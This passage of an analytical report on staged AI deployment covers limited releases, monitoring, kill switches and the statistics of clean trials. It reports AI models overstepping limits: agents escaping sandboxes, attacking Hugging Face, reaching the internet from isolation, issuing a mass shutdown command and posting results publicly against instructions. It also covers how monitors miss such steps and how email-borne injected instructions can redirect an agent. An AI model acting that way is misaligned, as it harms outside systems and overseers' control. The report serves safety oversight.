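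| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September: selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days | Advanced cyber functions, which only a small group of testers could use in full | It was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cyber risk | OpenAI planned wide access from the start, with more cyber access through its Daybreak programme |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September: cyber defenders in the Fairwind Program | The whole model | Its cyber capabilities could help attackers | Google strengthened its safeguards and released the model generally on 13 October |

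Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so Anthropic could give a few users a powerful version and everyone else a restricted one on the same day. This seems better than having to either release the powerful version to everyone or withhold the model entirely, because most people have no use for the dangerous functions. Anthropic later suspended both models for a time (discussed in the section on who decides on each stage).

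In three of these releases, the vetted users got a less restricted model than the public did. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google gave its defenders access without the usual cyber safeguards. That makes sense for people whose job is to look for security flaws, but their use doesn't test the safeguards that the public version depends on. A month of trouble-free use by defenders could show that they are trustworthy and that the model rarely does something harmful by itself, but not that the filters would stop a criminal.

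In April Anthropic sensibly planned to launch the new safeguards first on an upcoming Opus model, which was less dangerous than Mythos, and improve them there. Reactor operators test control rods at low power first for the same reason.

Wider release also depended on safeguards. Anthropic had said that it hoped to release Mythos-level models to everyone once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". It set this condition in advance and later published test results to support its claim to have met it, but it did not say what result would have been good enough. Google promised wider access "as soon as possible" while it improved its safeguards. Punto Informatico reports that in Google's own tests Argon then blocked more requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than earlier models did. That is good news, but Argon is more capable than those models,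 so its safeguards may need to be much better than theirs.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), Google's page for the general release, offers the model to developers, companies, scientists and consumers. The limited release had lasted 13 days, as long as the trial in the running example. Google had changed the safeguards in the meantime, so the version in the general release differed from the one most early users had tried.

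Access to the less restricted versions has widened more gradually. Anthropic extended Mythos Preview to organisations in more than fifteen countries, but still offers the newest version only to vetted organisations (*Claude Mythos 5.2*). On 6 October the company introduced three levels of cyber access, so a security team can apply for the level its work requires. This is a promising way to relax a limit on users, because a team that needs to analyse malicious software doesn't automatically get help with attacking networks.

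A limited release can reduce a developer's lead over its competitors. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in October that the company had held Mythos back for four months. Tech Trenches gives the period as February to June and quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei has an interest in making the sacrifice look large, but a four-month delay matters to a company whose competitors are only a few months behind. The partners had the model for the last nine weeks, so much of the delay came before any outside organisation was officially taking part.

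### Anthropic's limits on itself

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced several measures that apply mainly to Anthropic. Under the most unusual one, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at developing later models, according to The Standard. Tech Trenches reports that work on safety and security is exempt.

The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If a new model has a hidden fault, the wait gives people some time to notice it before the model helps build its successor.

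However, a fourteen-day wait is fairly short compared with the time between releases. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, with Fable 5.1 in between, so the average gap was about 76 days. The wait would take up less than a fifth of that. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei has proposed a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, which would take up most or all of the gap. The comparison is rough, because not every new version advances the frontier and a company may finish training a model long before releasing it. Researchers can also keep using the previous model during the wait, so the company loses only the advantage that the new one would have given them.

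The 14-day rule sets a waiting period but doesn't require Anthropic to learn anything in particular before it ends, though Anthropic could use the time to run tests and extend the wait if they went badly. The rule is also hard to check. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and that nobody outside can see whether it is keeping to the wait. Outsiders may be able to see more in future. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists with access similar to that of employees.

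Anthropic also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, the company postponed launches because its safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse. The words "full internal deployment" suggest that some employees may use a model before others do. This is a sensible way to stage a release inside a company, because a fault that reaches 50 researchers is easier to contain than one that reaches every programmer.

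Anthropic kept selling Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it had released three weeks earlier, so the pause was less dramatic than some headlines suggested. The company separately delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but this did not limit anyone's use of existing systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei saying that the setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays".

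### Would a wide release find faults faster?

Some people would rather release a system widely, find out what goes wrong and fix it quickly. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, makes a related argument that companies should adopt rough safety practices early and keep improving them, because research alone could take decades to produce mature ones. He compares this approach to how companies develop products, but he doesn't argue that they should release dangerous models this way.

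A wide release exposes faults faster. Suppose the agent causes one serious event per million tasks and monitoring catches half of these events, so on average the second event is the first the developer notices. Suppose the developer then needs a day to stop the agent.

| Tasks a day | Average time until the developer notices | Further events while it stops the agent | Total events |
|---|---|---|---|
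| 40,000 | 50 days | 0.04 | About 2 |
| 400,000 | 5 days | 0.4 | About 2.4 |
| 10,000,000 | About 5 hours | 10 | About 12 |

At full volume the developer finds the fault 50 days sooner, but about ten more outside systems suffer an unauthorised action. If these actions were as minor as spelling mistakes in reports, the wide release would be the better choice, because customers would get a useful product and a quick repair, and nobody would be much worse off. It would be the wrong choice if any one of the ten actions could shut down a hospital.

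The table also shows a weakness in the limited release. A 13-day trial at 40,000 tasks a day will probably end before the developer notices the fault. If the developer then goes straight to 10 million tasks a day, it will find the fault at that volume, after more events have occurred. The middle row is much better because, at ten times the trial's volume, the developer finds the fault in five days instead of 50 and can expect fewer than 0.5 additional events on average. Small releases are therefore most useful when the developer follows them with medium-sized ones.

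Supporters of wide release are also right that strangers find different problems, but a developer can find some of these without the heavy use that a wide release brings. It can pay people to attack the system, as Anthropic did, or admit a random sample of small customers under a low daily cap.

The argument for wide release is weakest when the danger is misuse. An attacker who gets a working exploit from a model still has it after the developer fixes the filter. He may not report how he got it, so the developer may learn about the fault only from the damage. A filter that is too strict often blocks harmless requests, but customers complain and the developer can fix it the same day. Anthropic therefore had good reason to release Fable 5 widely with strict filters and loosen them afterwards.

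### A first envelope for the agent

The developer in the running example would begin with its own staff, on accounts that cannot reach its training systems or its customers' data. It could then use the following limits for the 20 organisations, but should expect to revise the numbers.

| Limit | First setting | How the developer enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Named staff at 20 organisations, including some small ones | Login on the developer's servers |
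| Subject matter | Documents, data and software maintenance, but no security testing | Training and a filter |
| Tools and permissions | Read files, edit copies and draft emails, but not send, delete or pay | Account permissions |
| Network reach | Only addresses that the customer has approved | A firewall on a separate machine |
| Unattended work | 30 minutes, after which a person must approve the next step | A timer outside the agent |
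| Volume | 40,000 tasks a day in all, and at most 4,000 for one organisation | A counter on the developer's servers |
| Place | The developer's own data centres, and customers in countries where it has staff on call | Hosting and customer checks |

The cap of 4,000 tasks prevents one busy customer from supplying most of the evidence. If the trial reaches its full volume, no organisation will account for more than a tenth of the tasks.

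The time limit is probably the most burdensome. If one task in ten runs longer than 30 minutes and each approval takes three minutes, the 20 organisations will spend 200 hours a day on approvals, or ten hours each. At 10 million tasks a day, approvals would take 50,000 hours a day. The developer can't keep this limit in a general release, so it should use the trial to find out which approvals catch mistakes. It might later require approval only before the agent does something hard to undo.

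The network limit matters most here, because the serious event is an unauthorised action on an outside system. The firewall would block most such actions, though the agent could still misuse an approved address, for example by logging in to somebody else's account there. Following the example of the X-62A, the developer should also pause the task and call a person when the agent tries an unapproved address. The customer's original files are safe while the task is paused, because the agent has been editing copies.

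A good firewall makes the trial's results harder to interpret. If it blocks an agent's attempts to get into 50 outside systems, the trial will end with no serious events, just as it would if the agent had never tried. The developer should therefore record every blocked attempt and find out why it happened. Many will have harmless explanations, such as an attempt to download a missing program. The others are the developer's best evidence of what the agent would do with wider network access.

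## Monitoring the system in service

Once 20 organisations are using the agent, the developer needs other records besides the firewall's log of blocked attempts. Monitoring can fail at several points between an event and a response. The agent may do something that nobody recorded, the monitor may miss it, or staff may overlook a real alarm among thousands of false ones. Someone who does notice the alarm may have no authority to stop the agent.

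### What to record

The basic unit of monitoring is the individual action. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and a company's tools and checks each action before it happens. The software records the agent, the proposed action, the file or system it targets, its purpose, the time and any supporting evidence, such as an approved change request. It also records which version of the company's rules applied, because the rules may have changed by the time somebody investigates.

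Each record also contains a digest, a short code computed from the previous record, so later alterations can be detected. An intruder who controls the whole log could still rewrite all of it, so the developer should keep a copy of the latest digest somewhere else.

It helps to record which permissions the agent used as well as which it had. If it could edit spreadsheets throughout the trial but never did, the trial provides no evidence that it edits them safely.

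If the developer counts refusals for each customer, it can notice a sudden rise at one organisation. The rise may mean that somebody there is trying to misuse the agent, or that a filter is blocking an ordinary kind of work. The developer has to look at the requests to find out which.

Near misses are easy to overlook because they cause no damage. In its July account of a long-running model, OpenAI lists some actions that its new monitoring missed in a test and that the company judged to be low severity. In one, the model issued a command to shut down every program it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. A developer that records only damage would not have recorded this, even though a faster machine might have carried out the command.

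Some evidence has to come from people. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's incident plan accepts reports from automated monitoring, employees and users. A developer should also accept reports from people who are not its customers, since the owner of a server may be the only one who notices that an agent has logged in to it. The developer therefore needs to publish a contact address and have somebody who can match the time and network address of the login to a task.

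### Defining a serious event

The developer should define what counts as a serious event before release, because after an incident it will have a reason to prefer a narrow definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control as the risks that arise when people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes evading a developer's or user's controls, and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This definition reasonably describes a category of risk, but two reviewers could disagree about whether a particular login belongs in it.

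Such disagreements can matter a great deal. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California is suing OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Nobody can check that count without knowing what counts as an incident.

In the running example, the developer could define an unauthorised action on an outside system as logging in to, changing or sending data to that system when neither the customer's instructions nor the developer's settings allowed it. It should also settle the awkward cases in advance:

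- If the firewall blocks the attempt, it is a near miss.
- If the customer says afterwards that the login was fine, it still counts, because the agent did not know that.
- If the agent logs in to 50 servers during one task, that is one event, because the developer's tolerance is per task. The developer records the number of servers separately.
- If a customer told the agent to break in, the developer records it as misuse.

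Other failures need grades too. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts a four-level scale from an American military safety standard and attaches a response to each level. A catastrophic failure stops automated work. A critical failure needs human review before anybody relies on the result. People periodically check a sample of marginal failures, and software handles negligible ones. It seems wise to grade a near miss by the harm it could plausibly have done, which would put the shutdown command well above "negligible".

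### Misuse, faults and unauthorised action

Monitoring looks for three different problems, and the best evidence and the right response differ for each.

| | Misuse | Fault | Unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | A user gets the agent to help with something harmful | The agent attempts the task and gets it wrong | The agent does something that nobody permitted, perhaps in order to finish a legitimate task |
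| Best evidence | Requests and refusals across all of a user's sessions | Results, corrections and complaints | Tool use and network records, compared with what the agent was allowed to do |
| Who can judge it | The developer's misuse team | The customer | The customer and the developer's security team |
| First response | Suspend the account | Warn customers and restore the old version | Pause the session and check for damage |

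The developer should keep monitoring for unauthorised actions by the system separate from monitoring for misuse, because the user's role differs between them. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. This suits unauthorised actions, because the user knows what he asked for. It would be useless against misuse, because the alert would go to the person misusing the system.

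Unauthorised actions are also hard to recognise one at a time. OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something the user would not have approved, so its monitor now examines the whole session. To detect misuse, a developer may have to examine several sessions, or several accounts belonging to the same person.

An event can belong to two categories. If a criminal hides instructions in an email and the agent obeys them by logging in to a stranger's server, the cause is misuse by an outsider and the result is an unauthorised action by the agent. The developer should record the cause and the result separately. Otherwise it may block the criminal without fixing the weakness in the agent.

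### A monitor that could not see the errors

Early in a system's life, monitoring may be unable to detect individual errors. Boston and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Reins AI, tested their method on an AI system that performs a single audit procedure, searching for debts missing from a company's accounts. They generated a set of ten documents, such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements, for each of 120 fictional manufacturers. For 100 of these companies, they made a second set containing one planted error, for example a wrong total or a date out of sequence. The system processed each set once, for a total of 220 runs.

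The audit system was unfinished. One component treated every document as an invoice. Another was supposed to compare documents with each other but received nothing to compare. The system passed every document, whether or not it contained an error.

The monitors used records of how the system had processed the documents, and produced 10,453 findings. One monitor, which checked whether the extracted data had a basis in the document, produced 10,057 of them, about 46 in every run. This steady number correctly suggested a fault in the system rather than in the documents. The researchers had expected variation in the findings to reveal which sets of documents contained planted errors, but the findings for those sets were indistinguishable from the findings for clean sets. The system was making the same mistake on nearly every document, which hid any difference that a single wrong total might have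 made.

If a monitor gives the same readings with and without a planted error, a month without alerts during a limited release is no evidence that the system is free of such errors. The developer has to repair the connections between components, then plant errors again to check whether the monitor now detects them.

The study's evidence for its method of sorting findings is weaker. Fixed rules sent 10,210 findings to automated tracking and 243 to people, which the researchers present as a 43-fold reduction in work. But 220 of those 243 arose because the simulator counted hidden files created by Apple computers as documents, which led a monitor to report missing documents in every run. Without them, only 23 were left for people. The researchers had also given each monitor a severity level in advance, so the small number sent to people largely reflects the levels they chose.

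The sorting also misclassified the most widespread defect, the invoice mistake. The monitor that exposed it was labeled "marginal", so all 10,057 of its findings went to automated tracking without human review. A developer that copies this method should group findings by cause and have a person review any cause that produces thousands of them, however mild each one seems.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one system with two defects, on made-up documents for one procedure. They already knew about both defects, so the monitoring mostly confirmed what they knew. They predict that monitoring will begin to detect individual errors once engineers repair such defects, but they have not tested this. Their advice to start monitoring early still seems sound, because it takes little effort to learn in the first week that a component is receiving no input.

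### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose the developer has repaired such defects, and its monitor now catches 90 per cent of serious events and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless tasks. Almost every alarm is still false, because there are about a million harmless tasks for every serious event.

For general release, the developer adds a second check that examines only the tasks the monitor has flagged. It keeps 90 per cent of the real alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones.

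| Per day | Limited release, monitor only | General release, monitor only | General release, with second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 40,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Serious events | 0.04 | 10 | 10 |
| Real alarms | 0.036 | 9 | About 8 |
| False alarms | 40 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 13 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 90% | 81% |

In the limited release, a real alarm comes about once every 28 days. The 13-day trial would produce 520 false alarms and, on average, about 0.5 real ones. By the second week, a reviewer would have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false, and it would be bad to carry that habit into the general release.

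The second check makes the general release manageable, but it discards nearly one real alarm a day. The detection rate falls from 90 to 81 per cent, because the check keeps only 90 per cent of the real alarms. If human reviewers then dismiss one real alarm in ten, the rate falls to 73 per cent. The developer needs this final rate, not the monitor's original 90 per cent, to decide how much weight to give a trial without alarms.

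The first check should be sensitive because later checks can't recover events it misses. Suppose the developer adjusts the monitor to catch 98 per cent of serious events, and it then flags 1 per cent of harmless tasks. After the same second check, the overall detection rate is 88 per cent, but reviewers get about 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 100. They read about 1,250 extra alarms for each additional event caught. That might be worthwhile if the event is an intrusion into a hospital, and a third automated check could reduce the reviewers' workload.

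A threshold that works for small numbers can produce too many false alarms at this scale. Boston and colleagues flagged most measurements more than two standard deviations from the average in the worrying direction. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, about 2.3 per cent of them will cross that threshold even when nothing is wrong. That is tolerable in a run of ten documents, but at 10 million tasks a day it would mean about 230,000 flags a day.

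These calculations assume that the developer knows the monitor's error rates. It can measure the false alarm rate within days, because it has plenty of harmless tasks. The detection rate is much harder to measure, because the trial will probably include at most one serious event. The developer therefore has to stage some events, for example by having the agent log in to the developer's own dummy servers. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 staged logins, its true detection rate for logins of that kind is probably between about 83 and 94 per cent. The rate remains unknown for kinds of event that nobody thought to stage.

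Another way to look for missed events is to review tasks that raised no alarm. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI takes a random 5 per cent of the activity that passes its first screen and sends it for further review. In the running example, the first monitor misses one event a day at full volume. A 5 per cent sample would cover 500,000 tasks a day and include one of the missed events about every 20 days. Random samples are therefore much better at revealing common problems that the monitor was not built to find than at revealing rare ones.

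### Reviewers and privacy

If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alarm, the 40 alarms of the limited release take just under seven hours a day, which is one person's job. The 10,000 alarms of the general release would take more than 200 people. The second check reduces the work to 18 hours a day, or two to three people, but each alarm will probably take longer to review because the second check removes the easy cases. At 30 minutes each, the developer needs about seven people. It also needs reviewers at night and at weekends, since an alarm would arrive every 13 minutes on average.

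The limited release is a good time to test the second check, because one person can still read every alarm. The developer can run the check on the same alarms and compare its results with the reviewer's. The developer will then know how many false alarms the check removes before having to depend on it.

Cautious rules give human reviewers more work. The software that Mohsenzadegan and colleagues describe can allow an action, deny it or send it to a person, and it sends a person any action its rules do not cover. In 60,000 simulated cases, it never allowed an action that it should have stopped. But on 150 cases drawn from EU and Austrian regulation, it was more cautious than the two people who judged them, and a language model agreed with those people more closely than the software did. Sending unfamiliar actions to a person is sensible for a new agent, but if the developer never turns common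 decisions into rules, reviewers will spend most of their time approving the same few actions.

Every alarm may also lead a stranger to read a customer's documents. With the first monitor alone, the developer would open 10,000 harmless tasks a day. The second check reduces this to 100, so better filtering protects privacy as well as saving labour. Reviewers can also start with the list of actions and open the documents only if they need them. The developer should log what the reviewers read and tell customers about the arrangement before they sign up.

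Some customers' work is too confidential to share with the developer. Boston and colleagues used invented documents partly because client confidentiality rules do not permit controlled experiments on real ones. For such customers, the developer could run the monitor on the customer's own computers and receive only the alarms, but the customer's staff would then have to review them.

### What OpenAI says it monitors

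OpenAI has published more about its monitoring than most companies would after a bad summer. The figures that follow are its own.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict what a model can reach. It now trains its frontier models with no live internet access. OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring at this stage because it does not yet know how well the model behaves.

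In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work and may connect it to the internet, Slack, code and internal systems. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the same document, says OpenAI watches at this stage mainly for attempts to get around security limits, data leaving the company, and sensitive information going to unauthorised destinations. OpenAI says it monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

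OpenAI makes a weaker claim for external deployment, saying that it monitors frontier models in "most" settings. It describes this stage least, although this stage has the most users and the most private data.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a series of checks that follows the logic of the alarm calculation, starting with screening that takes little compute and ending with a human response. The first screen looks for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity, and OpenAI accepts many false alarms at this stage. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. OpenAI runs one kind of investigator for security incidents that may need immediate action and another for behaviour that its researchers want to study, so that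 urgent incidents do not hold up the research.

Much of this monitoring depends on the model's written reasoning. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. OpenAI calls this property *monitorability* and tests for it during training and before deployment. A developer should watch for changes in it, because the detection rate may fall with a new model even if the monitor stays the same.

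The main weakness in July was incomplete monitoring coverage. OpenAI's agents began the attack on Hugging Face during internal security tests for which the company had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. In August OpenAI explained that it had not monitored every run because it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, namely internal deployments and the training of frontier models.

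OpenAI later replayed the recorded attack with its new monitors on. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but the replay was not a strong test because OpenAI had strengthened the monitors in response to this same attack. Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation.

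### From alarm to stop

An incident in September was a better test, because nobody had planned it. A model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Somebody ended it by hand two and a half hours after the alarm, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*.

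The monitor worked, but the response was delayed because a stop mechanism failed and people did not know whose decision it was to stop the agent. A developer can prevent that confusion by giving the person on call the authority to stop the agent without asking anybody, and by promising not to blame that person for a false alarm. The developer should also rehearse the procedure, because the written version may name somebody who has changed jobs.

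On 9 November, in *Control Room*, OpenAI announced a central system of the same name that tracks the models running across its research infrastructure and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works. Each research job gets an identification number. When the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks that the job still has permission. After a stop order, Control Room refuses permission. The stop is delayed because the software keeps recent answers in a temporary cache, so it doesn't have to contact Control Room for every request. If Control Room itself breaks down, every request fails and the models stop.

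The 35 seconds are counted from the stop order, not from the event or the alarm, so in September Control Room would have saved time only after a person or the monitoring system had decided to use it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the underlying job may keep running after it loses access to the model, so a program that an agent has already started could presumably carry on. OpenAI has published no independent test of the system and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how often the alarm was false. Control Room covers only research, and OpenAI says it has separate ways to take down the models that serve customers.

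Still, the difference between 35 seconds and two and a half hours matters. In the running example, at the volume of general release, customers would start about 4,000 tasks in 35 seconds and about a million in two and a half hours. A million tasks is enough for one additional serious event on average.

Outsiders may soon be able to check some of these claims. ITPro reports that METR will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Apollo Research, another evaluator, will have access to records of flagged behaviour and of OpenAI's interventions.

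### Harm that the logs miss

Some harm appears long after the task that caused it. The agent might put the wrong renewal date in a contract, and the customer might notice only when the contract lapses. If customers take 30 days to notice such a mistake, the first complaint will arrive more than two weeks after the 13-day trial has ended. If the developer went straight from the trial to general release, customers would have run about 170 million more tasks by then.

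The developer can look for delayed harm by asking customers about a sample of finished tasks a month or two later. If one task in 50 contains a hidden mistake, a sample of 200 should reveal about four. The developer also has to keep records long enough to investigate, which conflicts with the customers' interest in having their data deleted. A reasonable compromise is to delete the documents early and keep the list of actions, times and software versions longer.

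Other harm happens where the developer has no logs. OpenAI reports that a model told to post its results only on Slack got out of its sandbox and submitted them to a public contest on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it and used its method in their own entries. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which a third company was testing. The copying did no obvious damage, but a customer's confidential file could spread the same way, and the developer's logs would show only the first upload.

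A developer depends on other people to report some kinds of harm, and they may not know that an AI agent was responsible. The developer can make reporting easier by having the agent identify itself when it contacts an outside system, with a name and an address for complaints. Nobody has to report harm from an office agent in the way that American driverless-car companies have to report crashes, so a developer that receives no complaints should first send a test complaint to check that the address works.

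## Deciding when a limit can be relaxed

Suppose the 20 organisations complete their 520,000 tasks over the 13 days and the developer's monitoring finds no serious event. This is encouraging, but weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. An agent that averaged one serious event per million tasks, the most the developer tolerates, would have a 59 per cent chance of completing the trial without one. An agent with three times that rate would still have a 21 per cent chance.

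### What a clean trial shows

Let p be the chance that a single task causes a serious event, and assume that tasks are independent. The chance that n tasks all pass without a serious event is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. To find the value of p that would give a clean record a 5 per cent chance, the developer sets e⁻ⁿᵖ to 0.05, which gives np = 3.0, so p = 3/n.

The *rule of three* gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/n on the event rate when n tasks pass without an event. For 520,000 clean tasks, the bound is 5.8 per million. If the true rate were higher, a run of that many tasks would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of finishing without an event. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but the developer cannot yet rule out a rate of 5.8 per million, which would mean 58 events a day on general release.

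The developer detected no events, but monitoring may also have missed some. If monitoring detects a share d of events, the bound rises to 3/(dn). At the 81 per cent detection rate from the alarm calculation, the bound is 7.1 per million, or 71 events a day.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends first asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make some unobserved side effects look more common than they are. An AI developer may likewise object after a short trial that the rule overstates the risk, but the remedy is to observe the system in more use.

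| Events detected | Upper bound after 520,000 tasks, per million | Tasks needed to show one per million | Days at 40,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 3.0 million | 75 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 4.7 million | 119 |
| 2 | 12.1 | 6.3 million | 157 |
| 3 | 14.9 | 7.8 million | 194 |

The table assumes that every event is detected. If only 81 per cent are detected, the 75 days become 93. Observing one event raises the bound from 5.8 to 9.1 per million, because the chance of seeing at most one event falls to 5 per cent only when the expected number reaches 4.74.

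An agent that is safe enough can also easily fail this standard. An agent twice as safe as the developer requires would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing three million tasks without an event, and one ten times as safe would have a 74 per cent chance. To have a good chance of passing on the first attempt, an agent must therefore be much safer than the developer requires.

### How much more use a clean record supports

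The release authority also needs to know how likely the next stage is to go well. Bayesian statistics can answer this, but it needs a *prior*, a statement of what the developer believed before the trial. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Under it, the average chance of k clean tasks is 1/(k + 1). Dividing the result for n + m tasks by the result for n gives the chance that the next m tasks are clean after n clean ones:

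(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

The chance that the next stage passes without an event is 91 per cent if it has a tenth as many tasks as the clean record, and 50 per cent if it has the same number. For the first day of general release, with 10 million tasks, the chance is 5 per cent.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same result for running time. For an observer with no prior knowledge of a program, 1,000 hours without failure gives an even chance of another 1,000, so an even chance of a billion hours without failure requires observing a billion first. A stronger prior reduces the testing needed, but nearly all the confidence then comes from the prior. In one of their examples, a person who can test for only 1,000 hours must already believe that the median time to failure is a million hours to believe it after the test.

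The uniform prior is too pessimistic for an agent that has already passed careful tests, since it assigns only a one-in-a-million chance to a rate below one per million. The developer still has to justify a more optimistic prior, and its record with earlier models is weak justification. Littlewood and Strigini apply a formula to development methods that gives a six-in-seven chance of success on the next attempt after five successes in five attempts. They consider even this optimistic because the next product may differ from the earlier ones.

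Finding and fixing faults improves a program more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data from a command and control system in which nearly twelve times as much total testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. Each later fault took longer to find, and fixing it improved the program less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated such a trend for six programs to the point where each would have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The last bug that had to be fixed to reach that point would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

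The developer's tolerance is much less strict than that. At the volume of general release, customers complete three million tasks in about seven hours, so the developer could easily measure a rate of one per million if it were willing to take the risk. But if one kind of event were so bad that it was acceptable only once in ten billion tasks, the developer would need 30 billion tasks without one, which would take more than eight years of general release.

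Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, offer a more practical method. They calculate how much further a system can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds a chosen limit, and call this distance the *confidence horizon*. The assessor states only one belief in advance, the probability that the system has no dangerous fault. For the remaining probability, the method assumes the worst case, a fault that causes failures rarely enough to have gone unnoticed so far but often enough to matter in the next stage.

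The table applies both methods to the agent. The last column uses their figures.

| Next stage compared with the clean record | Tasks in the next stage | Chance of no event, from the uniform prior | Initial confidence in "no dangerous fault" needed for a 95% chance of no event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 times | 104,000 | 83% | 50% |
| Equal | 520,000 | 50% | 82% |
| 5 times | 2.6 million | 17% | 92% |
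| 10 times | 5.2 million | 9% | 93% |
| 100 times | 52 million | 1% | 95% |

A clean trial raises the developer's confidence from 50 to 95 per cent in the top row but barely changes it in the bottom row, so there the developer has to start about as confident as it wants to end up. Going straight to general release would put the developer in the bottom row within a week.

Few people could claim even 50 per cent confidence that an AI agent has no dangerous fault. For complex systems, Bishop and colleagues suggest a weaker claim, that the failure rate is too low to matter over the period in question. That claim is easier to defend for the next 100,000 tasks than for the next 50 million. They accept that the method fits only the early stages of a complex system. A single mishap destroys all the confidence built up so far, and a large enough fleet will eventually have mishaps even if it is acceptably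 safe.

The horizon runs out sooner as use of the system grows. In one of their examples, a company runs five vehicles in a restricted site such as a mine for two years, or 120 vehicle-months. A fivefold horizon is then 600 vehicle-months, which would last the same five vehicles ten years. If the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon lasts only about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year, then ten, keeps the horizon from falling below 15 months. For the agent, a fivefold horizon of 2.6 million tasks would last 65 days at the trial's volume, six and a half days at ten times that volume, and six hours in general release.

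Aircraft regulators may already be relying on this kind of reasoning without saying so. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that a new type may make around a thousand test flights before certification, whereas the Airbus A320 family had by then made more than 62 million. The test flights could never support a prediction for the type's whole life, but they might support one for the first six months with a few aircraft. Experience from those six months could then support a prediction for the next six with a larger fleet.

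### Where the sums fail

These calculations assume that future tasks resemble past ones. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and the organisations in a trial are rarely typical. Suppose only 520 of the trial's tasks involved payroll records, but 5 per cent of tasks will in general release, or 500,000 a day. The rule of three also works for subgroups, and if none of the 520 tasks produced an event, the upper bound on the event rate is about 0.6 per cent. The trial result would then be compatible with up to about 2,900 events a day in payroll tasks.

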